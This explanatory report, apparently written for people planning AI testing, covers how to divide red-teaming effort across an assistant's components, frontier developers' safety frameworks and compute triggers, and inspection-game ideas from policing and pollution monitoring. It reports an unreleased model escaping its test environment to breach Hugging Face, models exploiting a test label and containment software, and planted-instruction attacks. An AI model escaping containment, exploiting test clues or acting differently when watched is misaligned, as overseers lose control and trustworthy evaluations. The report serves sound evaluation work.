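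The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that the test set is large enough to contain the dangerous kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that this happens when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion in deployment will include about 100. The line then describes only the other prompts. The paper proposes retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, but this doesn't help a shop that rents its model.

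Angell and colleagues predicted harm on unseen requests more successfully, after measuring each request's failure probability. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference, so a harmful answer that was 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counted as a thousandth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating each request, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with one wording of each request may miss a dangerous wording.

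*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how common a bad result is using only the model's answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, creates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of the next group pass the second, and 25% of the third group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.25%. Ordinary red-teaming also moves toward bad results but doesn't track these proportions, so it can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. When tested on excessively long answers, the method worked with as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts are artificial, so the probability doesn't apply directly to the shop's customers.

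### Why the number of failures is a poor target

A team that judges a campaign by its number of findings will move effort toward whatever fails most easily. Suppose the shop's testers divided their 200 hours to find as many defects as possible, using the original estimates:

| | Hours to avert the most loss | Hours to find the most defects |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 57 | 79 |
| Refund tool | 113 | 19 |
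| Retrieval | 30 | 47 |
| Instructions | 0 | 56 |
| Expected defects found | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Loss averted | $72,200 | $50,700 |

The second plan finds almost twice as many defects but averts 30% less loss, and does worse than an equal split. The best plan looks unproductive by comparison because 113 hours on the refund tool have an 80% chance of finding nothing. A tester whose pay or reputation depended on findings would have good reason to avoid that plan.

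An adaptive program can make the same mistake. CART's random draws use the number of failures in each category, regardless of severity. CART separately scores each finding from 1 to 5 for severity, potential spread of harm and how reliably the failure recurs, and adds the judge's confidence. Under Zhang and colleagues' weights, a failure rated 5 for severity and spread but 1 for recurrence scores 4.2 if the judge is certain. A trivial failure that recurs every time scores 2.6, so a team that added up the scores would value two such failures, totaling 5.2, above the serious one.

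The counted failures may not be real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Automatic scorers that make this mistake flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 2% of attacks really succeed, only about 6% of the reported successes are real. Thompson sampling would work poorly with such scores, because a component where no attack works would appear to fail 30% of the time, and one where 10% of attacks work would appear to fail 36%.

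*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the rate of confirmed discoveries alongside their severity, novelty and reproducibility, the range of threats covered, and the share of false alarms. These measures make duplicates easier to spot, but a team still has to decide how much each one matters. The shop can score the work in dollars by crediting testers with the loss that each distinct, confirmed defect could have caused, and with the reduction in estimated risk when a thorough search finds nothing.

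## How AI developers and government evaluators decide what to test

The shop can estimate the dollar cost of a failure in its refund tool. Companies that develop the most capable AI models have a harder time estimating the cost of their worst failures, so they publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and set triggers for testing. A trigger is a condition, such as a test score or a large change to a model, that starts a more expensive evaluation.

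### Triggers at three developers

Anthropic used to test its models at fixed intervals. Anthropic (2026) records that one round came three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests skipped basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In February 2026 it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around risk reports, which cover all its deployed models together, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July.

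Gomez and colleagues count roughly 110 days between major releases, so one or two new models would usually come out in six months. Anthropic therefore also updates its assessments of individual models between reports. In some cases, a comparison with an earlier model triggers a report. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

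OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new models that advance what AI can do, and to existing models when the company greatly changes how people can use them. OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds". Experts then examine the model in more depth. The results show whether the model reaches the High or Critical level in each risk area.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts with early-warning evaluations, which are meant to detect a dangerous ability before a model fully has it. In April 2026 the company added an intermediate step. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, a model that reaches a "tracked" level gets a proportionate assessment, and the heavier requirements apply only at a "critical" level.

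| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Regular risk reports, plus updates on individual models | A more capable model or a major change in its use | Tracked and critical capability levels |
| Earlier, cheaper tests | Automated tests of ability | Automated tests with indicative thresholds | Early-warning evaluations |
| Deeper work | A written case about the remaining risk, sometimes with outside review | Expert red-teaming and laboratory studies | A broader assessment of abilities and risks |
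| Main risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |

Deeper testing can be very expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The $1.9 million biology trial was a test of this kind.

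All three frameworks leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns whether AI has doubled the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which no single test can measure. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework is underspecified and doesn't state how much assurance safeguards must provide.

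A trigger also fails if the company misjudges a model before testing it. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Naming a reference model makes the rule easier to apply, but someone still has to judge how capable the new model is during training.

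OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. It used the existing categories the next month when it released GPT-6 Astra.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests in each of the three risk areas. In biology, four sets of questions check whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon. The thresholds are based on human experts' scores.

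| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. In the third test, this adds 16 successes and moves Astra from well below the threshold to above it.

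Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as High risk and kept the matching safeguards. It acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Such a study is less useful before release if the company is willing to apply the safeguards anyway, because the result is unlikely to change what the company does. It would be more useful to a company that wanted to remove the safeguards.

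Four other tests concern whether a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Astra stayed below all four thresholds. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one of them, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions of Astra worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true".

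Cybersecurity received both automated and expert testing. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had nearly mastered them, but Astra already scores 100% on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspects that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

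Experts tested whether Astra could break into a well-protected browser and an operating system while they supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to break into the browser, and the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took up to 12 hours. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it would have recorded that Astra failed to break in.

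A single success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often the model would succeed. Based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It applied that label as a result of further evaluations.

In the third area, AI self-improvement, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. That was below the company's threshold for High.

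Outside groups repeated or extended some of the work:

- SecureBio tested two versions of the model without production safeguards to measure its biological abilities, and two configurations with safeguards. On virology troubleshooting, it measured 57.8%, close to OpenAI's own result.
- Irregular, a security company, gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest.
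- Gray Swan helped test resistance to planted instructions.

Outside testers may have only days or weeks for such work, as they did with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The choice of risk areas also depends on the law. OpenAI has a separate governance framework for complying with California's and the EU's rules (OpenAI, 2026). It includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas in the company's own framework. A company can therefore have two lists of risk areas to assess, and its testing team has to work out which list determines the team's budget.

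### Training compute as a trigger

Regulators have relied on a simpler trigger, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before releasing such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

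Training compute is a practical measure for screening models because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on whether a tester asks the right questions. Screening by compute is reasonable if the models trained with the most compute are also the most dangerous.

Training compute has become a weaker indicator of which models are at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, those models didn't trigger the law's release requirements. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained any model above the threshold, and it publishes system cards whether or not the law requires them. A competitor could keep its models below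 the threshold and publish much less.

The California threshold covers only a small share of the models that matter most. Lowering it would cover more of them, but also more models that pose little risk. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train could be matched the next year with about 7 × 10^25, below California's threshold. Two years after that, it would take about 7 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

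Outsiders also have trouble checking how much compute was used to train a model. Anthropic reports that public estimates for its models have typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them would have misjudged which models the law covered.

Early safety frameworks used "effective compute" to account for better algorithms, counting efficiency gains as extra computing. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would check for a fourfold increase since the last full assessment, while Google DeepMind aimed under its first framework to test again after each sixfold increase. Effective compute tracks ability better than raw compute does, but developers have to estimate it rather than count it.

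*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches an agreed limit. The proposal doesn't set the exact limit. Perplexity would reflect better algorithms, which raw compute doesn't, but not new tools or permissions, which can make the same model much more dangerous.

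SB 53 provides for annual reviews of its definitions starting in 2027. A compute threshold could still be one of several triggers for testing, alongside test scores and significant changes in what a model can access. A developer should not be able to skip testing just because its model does not meet one of them.

### Evaluation under the EU code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria such as their abilities and number of users, so it can still include an efficient model.

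Companies can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they define in advance. These can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. Companies must also do a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market.

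The full assessment includes advanced model evaluations and open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Testers must test the model with tools and supporting software like those it will have when deployed, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out its abilities. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The company must meet three conditions:

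1. It doesn't foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

This saves effort when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. The second condition can be strict. Suppose a company compares a new model with an equally capable older one on ten benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. Without a margin of error, the new model would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons. A generous margin solves that problem but lets through a model that is slightly better at everything, so much depends on what counts as negligible.

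The exemption also relies on what the company already knows. A benchmark for biological knowledge won't detect that a new model is easier to manipulate through planted documents, so someone has to suspect a difference and test for it. If the shop replaced its model with another that scores the same, it would still have a reason to retest the refund tool with hostile tickets.

### Government institutes and outside auditors

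Government evaluators must also choose what to test, and they have less money than the companies. According to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which the UK's AISI published in 2024 under its earlier name, the institute concentrates on the most advanced systems and selects them by estimating how much harm their abilities could do to national security and society. It also considers how accessible a system is, since more people can misuse a widely available model. It tests systems before and after release.

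These criteria resemble severity and exposure in a risk score, but AISI doesn't convert them into hours of testing. The institute also depends on companies for access, so it can choose the right system and still be unable to examine the component that matters. For example, it could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

Outside auditors tend to define depth by access and duration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers can use the level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, and it would help a regulator ask for deeper checks where a failure would be worse. The levels don't determine which parts of a system the auditor should examine first.

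Some reviewers work from a company's own evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a draft internal review from Anthropic and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to point out where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. Such a review takes much less effort than repeating the tests, but it can miss failures that the company's tests missed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports for making Anthropic more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

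Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The reports also cover models that outsiders can't use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model in the August 2026 report scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. An evaluator who waited for public releases would not have known to look at that model.

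OpenAI is trying to give assessors more access by having them work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They will have a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, and rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Assessors with this access could trace a suspected problem from the model into the software around it, which an outside group with capped access to the model can't do. OpenAI keeps a say in what they examine through a process for agreeing and revising the scope with them.

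### The model or the system around it

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming concentrates too much on flaws in the model. Such testing misses problems like Microsoft's outdated video library and, more seriously, the Hugging Face breach. That breach required a model that could attack another company, but also a test environment it could escape from and a lack of monitoring.

A model's behavior also depends heavily on how the developer sets up access to it. With the usual safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program that gives selected organizations more freedom for defensive security work. The increase is intended, but a single score for Astra would describe at most one of these setups. The 92% figure would apply if someone stole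 an account with Daybreak Blue access.

Protection differs between the interfaces that software developers use to reach the model. OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in one older interface, on the grounds that the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. In another, some requests have no lasting identifier, so the monitor can send alerts but can't link the requests into one conversation or pause it automatically. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal these gaps.

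One reason to concentrate on the model is that every product built on it has the same weaknesses. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same model. If an hour of testing leads to a fix worth ten cents to each shop, it averts $1,000 in losses, more than the $640 that the shop's best first hour would avert. A model developer can also make improvements that no customer could. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts involving cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that switch their products to the new model get this benefit without doing any work on it themselves.

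OpenAI turns off the safeguards during some of these tests, with good reason. A filter can hide a weakness that would show up in a product with a weaker filter, and evaluators have to get past a model's refusals to learn what it can do. But tests run this way measure one layer, so they can't establish whether the layers fail together.

The two arguments apply to different budgets. A model supplier should put much of its testing effort into the model, because it can fix the model and each fix benefits many customers. The shop can't retrain the model, so it should spend its hours testing the permissions, documents and filters it controls, and attacking the complete assistant. A supplier that runs its own products and test environments is also in the shop's position, so it needs to test those as systems too.

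In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to plant instructions in documents, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attacks on the shop succeeded at the same rate and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, so the shop would still need a low refund limit even with a very good model.

OpenAI has begun to use its models to test the software around them. Sandbox Bench, a new internal test, gives a model 22 flawed programs like those OpenAI uses to contain AI agents. They include five runtimes, which execute code; 14 parsers, which read files; and three proxies, which control connections to the outside. Astra broke into four runtimes, five parsers and one proxy, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into only one program. OpenAI intends the results to show where stronger protection would help most.

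These results are close to the estimates needed to divide a budget, and they would put the runtimes first. But OpenAI chose programs that contained a flaw, so the results measure how easily Astra exploits flaws, not how common flaws are. The sample includes only three proxies, which is too few to rank proxies against parsers. Severity also depends on what an attacker can reach through each program, and OpenAI places further barriers around the runtimes.

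OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's protections by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before wide internal use, and protection against misuse after release. It does not allocate testing hours among the stages. Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity", but also does not specify how much effort each risk should receive.

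No developer, regulator or institute appears to publish how it divides testing effort between components and why. The closest example in the Astra card is a choice between two kinds of weapon. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results to set the risk level for both. Under the marginal-return rule, severity alone wouldn't justify having no separate chemistry tests. OpenAI would also need to estimate how likely its models are to be more dangerous in chemistry than in biology, and how quickly a modest set of chemistry tests would reveal that.

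## Attackers who can predict where testing will go

If a developer published how it divides testing effort, customers and regulators could judge the plan, but attackers could also see which components were tested least. Attackers can sometimes guess this anyway. In the FAR.AI talk, protections took hours to break for biological requests but only minutes for other harmful categories. Anyone who knew which dangers companies take most seriously could have predicted that gap.

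A supplier or an internal team may also anticipate the plan and prepare only for the test it expects. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that emitted far less in official tests than on the road. A model might also behave differently if it recognizes a test. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra records that some versions noticed a clue in one test's software.

An outside attacker looks for the weakest part, so the shop can either avoid leaving one part much weaker than the rest or stop attackers from learning which part is weakest. A supplier has something to lose by failing a test, so the shop can influence the supplier's work by making a test likely enough.

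### Minimizing the worst loss

The shop's original plan minimizes the total expected loss. That is the right goal for accidents, because customers will run into defects in every component and the shop bears the loss from all of them.

The total expected loss matters less if an attacker has time for only one component. Suppose this attacker knows how the shop divided its testing hours and knows the shop's estimates, but not which defects remain, and attacks the component with the highest expected loss. The shop should then make that highest loss as small as possible. The table compares the two plans, with losses in thousands of dollars.

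| | Hours for the smallest total | Loss remaining | Hours for the smallest worst case | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 57 | 9.7 | 42 | 13.0 |
| Refund tool | 113 | 19.3 | 153 | 13.0 |
| Retrieval | 30 | 4.8 | 5 | 13.0 |
| Instructions | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 200 | 37.0 | 200 | 42.2 |

The worst-case plan no longer leaves the refund tool as the obvious target, but the total loss averted falls from $72,200 to $67,000.

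To find the worst-case plan, the shop keeps moving hours to whichever component has the most expected loss remaining, until the components that receive hours are level. Writing m for that shared level, each of them gets

h = (1/a) × ln(pL/m)

and the shop adjusts m until the hours add up to 200. The instructions get nothing because their $3,200 is already below the level of the others.

When a component is slow to test, it can get fewer hours in the plan for accidents but more in the plan for attackers. Halving the refund tool's discovery rate slightly lowers its hours in the plan for accidents, but raises them from 153 to 188 in the plan for attackers, because the tool would otherwise be an even more attractive target.

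A shop that worries about both can get much of the protection with a small increase in expected loss. Suppose it gives the refund tool 130 hours and divides the other 70 by the marginal-return rule. The worst case falls by about $3,000, nearly half of the possible improvement, while the total expected loss rises by only about $600. Moving the first hours adds little to the expected loss because the funded components all have the same marginal return under the original plan.

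The worst-case plan also assumes that the attacker can attack only once. Someone attacking an online assistant may be able to try every component. The losses then add up, as they do with accidents, and the original plan is better. The worst-case plan fits an attacker who has to commit to one target, for instance because preparing an attack takes weeks or because the shop would shut down the assistant after the first incident.

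### Drawing lots

Some tests can't be divided into hours. Suppose the shop can afford one outside audit, which will find any defect in the component it covers. The refund tool has an expected loss of $60,000 and the output filter $30,000. If the shop always audits the refund tool, an attacker who knows this will attack the filter, and the expected loss is $30,000.

The shop can do better by drawing lots. Let q be the probability that it audits the refund tool, and suppose the attacker knows q but not the result of the draw. In thousands of dollars:

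expected loss if the attacker chooses the refund tool = 60(1 − q)

expected loss if the attacker chooses the filter = 30q

The attacker will choose whichever loss is larger. Raising q lowers one loss and raises the other, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal. This happens when q is 2/3, which makes both losses $20,000. The lottery has cut the worst case by a third without any extra testing.

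The odds of auditing each component have to reflect the loss an attack on it would cause. A coin toss would leave the refund tool unaudited half the time, and the worst case would be $30,000, the same as with no lottery.

Randomizing can also increase losses. Against accidents, the lottery leaves an average total loss of $40,000, compared with $30,000 if the shop always audits the refund tool. The lottery's expected loss is also $40,000 if the attacker learns the result of the draw, because the attacker can then choose the unaudited component. If the shop thinks a leak is more likely than not, it should always audit the refund tool.

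A lottery also loses its advantage when the audit is weak. If the audit found only half the defects, always auditing the refund tool would leave $30,000 of expected loss in each component, and any lottery would leave more than that in the refund tool.

The shop should also divide its testing hours where it can, rather than assign them by lottery. The worst-case plan gives the refund tool 153 hours and leaves an expected loss of $13,000 there. A lottery that gave the tool all 200 hours with a 76% chance, and none otherwise, would also average about 153 hours but would leave an expected loss of about $20,300. Testers would find little in the hours beyond 153, not enough to make up for the times when the tool gets no testing.

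So randomizing against attackers is best justified for thorough tests that the shop can't split. Regulators have a separate reason to choose some inspections at random, which is to get unbiased data.

### Committing to the odds

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and quickly detect any that still occur. The inspector may also gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership.

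Suppose a supplier updates the shop's output filter every month and can save $10,000 by skipping a safety check. If the shop inspects the update and finds that the supplier skipped the check, the supplier loses a contract worth $50,000. An inspection costs the shop $2,000, and a skipped check that nobody notices costs it $20,000 on average.

Without a commitment, neither side can stick to one action. If the supplier always did the check, the shop would have no reason to pay for inspections, and the supplier could then safely skip the check. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior, the shop inspects 20% of updates and the supplier skips the check 10% of the time. The shop's average cost is $2,000 per update.

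Now suppose the shop commits publicly to inspecting slightly more than 20% of updates, chosen at random. Skipping the check would cost the supplier more than $10,000 on average, so it always does the check. The shop's cost falls to just over $400 per update, although it inspects about as often as before. The commitment has to be believable, since the shop will be tempted to stop paying for inspections that never find anything.

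Security games apply the same idea to guards and attackers. They are usually modeled as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before acting. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) cites a proof that the leader is never worse off in equilibrium for committing to a set of probabilities over its actions. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off, just as a player who announces "rock" before a game of rock, paper, scissors will lose to an opponent who responds with paper.

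In a security game, the attacker's stakes can also differ from the defender's. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, an attacker gains 30 by attacking an unguarded target and loses 10 by attacking a guarded one. If the target is guarded with probability c, the attacker expects 30(1 − c) − 10c, which is negative once c exceeds 75%. An anonymous attacker who sends messages to a chatbot may lose almost nothing by failing. Random testing might still limit the damage such an attacker does, but it probably won't deter the attempt.

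### Patrols at the Los Angeles airport

Jain and colleagues built a program called ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007. It chooses where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals dog teams should patrol. More valuable targets get more coverage, but the schedule for any one day is random.

The police had previously rotated their checkpoints with some random changes. Old schedules showed that they never used the same location two days in a row, so an attacker who saw a checkpoint knew that its location would be clear the next day. People are generally poor at producing random sequences, and a red-team leader who picks components "at random" may leave similar patterns.

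In simulations using the airport's own estimates, three dog teams following ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal odds. However, the simulated attackers behaved exactly as ARMOR's model assumes, so its schedule was almost certain to do better.

The evidence from actual use is weaker. Police at airport checkpoints detected four drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. But the number of checkpoints also varied, and drug offenses are a poor measure of protection against terrorists. A successful deterrent might even lower the number of offenses police find. Jain and colleagues didn't run a long controlled trial, partly because attackers would react to changes in strategy during the trial. Outside experts praised the system and the police kept using it, which suggests it was practical but doesn't show that it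 prevented an attack.

*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, by Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, describes a more controlled test of a similar program for ticket checks on the Los Angeles Metro. Over 21 weekdays in 2013, pairs of officers followed either schedules from a security game or schedules that gave every possible move the same odds. The officers didn't know which kind they had, and they could abandon an instruction if they thought another place would be more fruitful. They abandoned instructions eight times in ten days with the equal-odds schedules and never in 11 days with the security-game schedules.

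Red-teamers might likewise ignore a lottery that keeps sending them to unpromising components, so weighting the odds by expected loss could help get the random plan followed. The trial was too short to test whether unpredictability itself works. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that riders had little chance to learn the patrol pattern in 21 days.

Interruptions can also ruin a randomized plan. In the same researchers' simulations, when officers abandoned their schedule after any delay, raising the probability of a delay from zero to 5% increased the share of riders who found it worthwhile to evade the fare from 11% to 74%. That share barely changed when the program gave delayed officers new instructions for their current place and time. If a serious defect in the filter takes up a week that the shop had reserved for a random audit, the shop should reschedule the audit instead of dropping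 it.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) shows how people respond to a test when they know its dates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to check whether counties meet limits on particle pollution. Many monitors run only one day in six to save money, on dates the agency publishes a year ahead. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

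Because satellites take readings on both monitored and unmonitored days, Zou could use their data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

The gap was much larger than that average in some places. It exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. The readings were therefore least accurate in the counties most likely to exceed the limit.

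Several checks make a coincidence unlikely. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. The gap also disappeared at 490 sites after monitoring ended there. Local governments probably contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy.

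At sites that monitored one day in three, the average gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. More frequent testing can therefore reduce this kind of gaming even if the dates are public. It may not eliminate it, because Zou found a response at those of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

A team that knows when the shop will test its assistant could tighten the filter for that week and loosen it afterwards. The shop could check for this by comparing its logs from test days and ordinary days, much as Zou used the satellite. Random test dates would also help, provided the team can't cancel a test. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether air monitors tended to shut down when local officials expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

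### Fixed and rotating police checkpoints

The pollution study compares days under one published schedule. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) compares a predictable plan with an unpredictable one, using a randomized trial run in 2010 and 2011 in Rajasthan, India, where police had hardly ever checked for drunk driving. Of 223 police stations, 147 ran evening checkpoints and 76 served as the comparison group.

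Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations were to hold checkpoints only at the top-ranked place, on the same day each week if possible. Others moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days. Stations in both groups held one, two or three checkpoints a week.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the campaign and the following 90 days. At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, while fixed checkpoints had no clear effect on either. The difference between the two strategies was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* summarizes an earlier version of the study, in which rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 29% and deaths by 30%.

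The more often police used a fixed checkpoint, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night, but the number caught at rotating checkpoints did not decline in this way. Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were and avoided them, which made even the best location much less useful.

However, the rotating stations also covered three roads instead of one. The trial didn't include a published rotation among the same three roads, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from surprise and how much from wider coverage. For the shop, the trial is therefore better evidence against testing only the riskiest component than for keeping a broad plan secret.

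It is also hard to predict where people will go to avoid a check. On one night after the campaign, stations that had fixed their checkpoints at the best location and comparison stations both held a checkpoint at their second-best location. The first group caught about a third fewer drunk drivers, though this could be chance, so there was no sign that drivers had moved to the second-best location. Banerjee and colleagues' model of driver behavior suggests that drivers expected checks there too and tried the third location instead, where they thought checks were unlikely. Attackers may similarly go to the component they believe nobody tests, even if it isn't the next most valuable.

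### When an announcement works better

Unpredictable testing has a drawback when the shop wants to change what a supplier does. If the shop might test any requirement, the chance that it will test a particular one may be too small to justify the supplier's work to meet it.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests with speed traps. Lazear shows that the best policy depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Students who find learning difficult should know exactly what the test requires, although critics of high-stakes tests worry that students will learn only what is on them.

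The same reasoning applies to the shop's supplier. Suppose the contract has ten safety requirements, the shop can check two, and the supplier pays a $10,000 penalty for each failure the shop finds. If the shop chooses the two secretly and at random, each requirement the supplier neglects costs it $2,000 on average.

| Policy | Requirements met at $1,500 each | Requirements met at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
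| Check any two of the ten | 10 | 0 |
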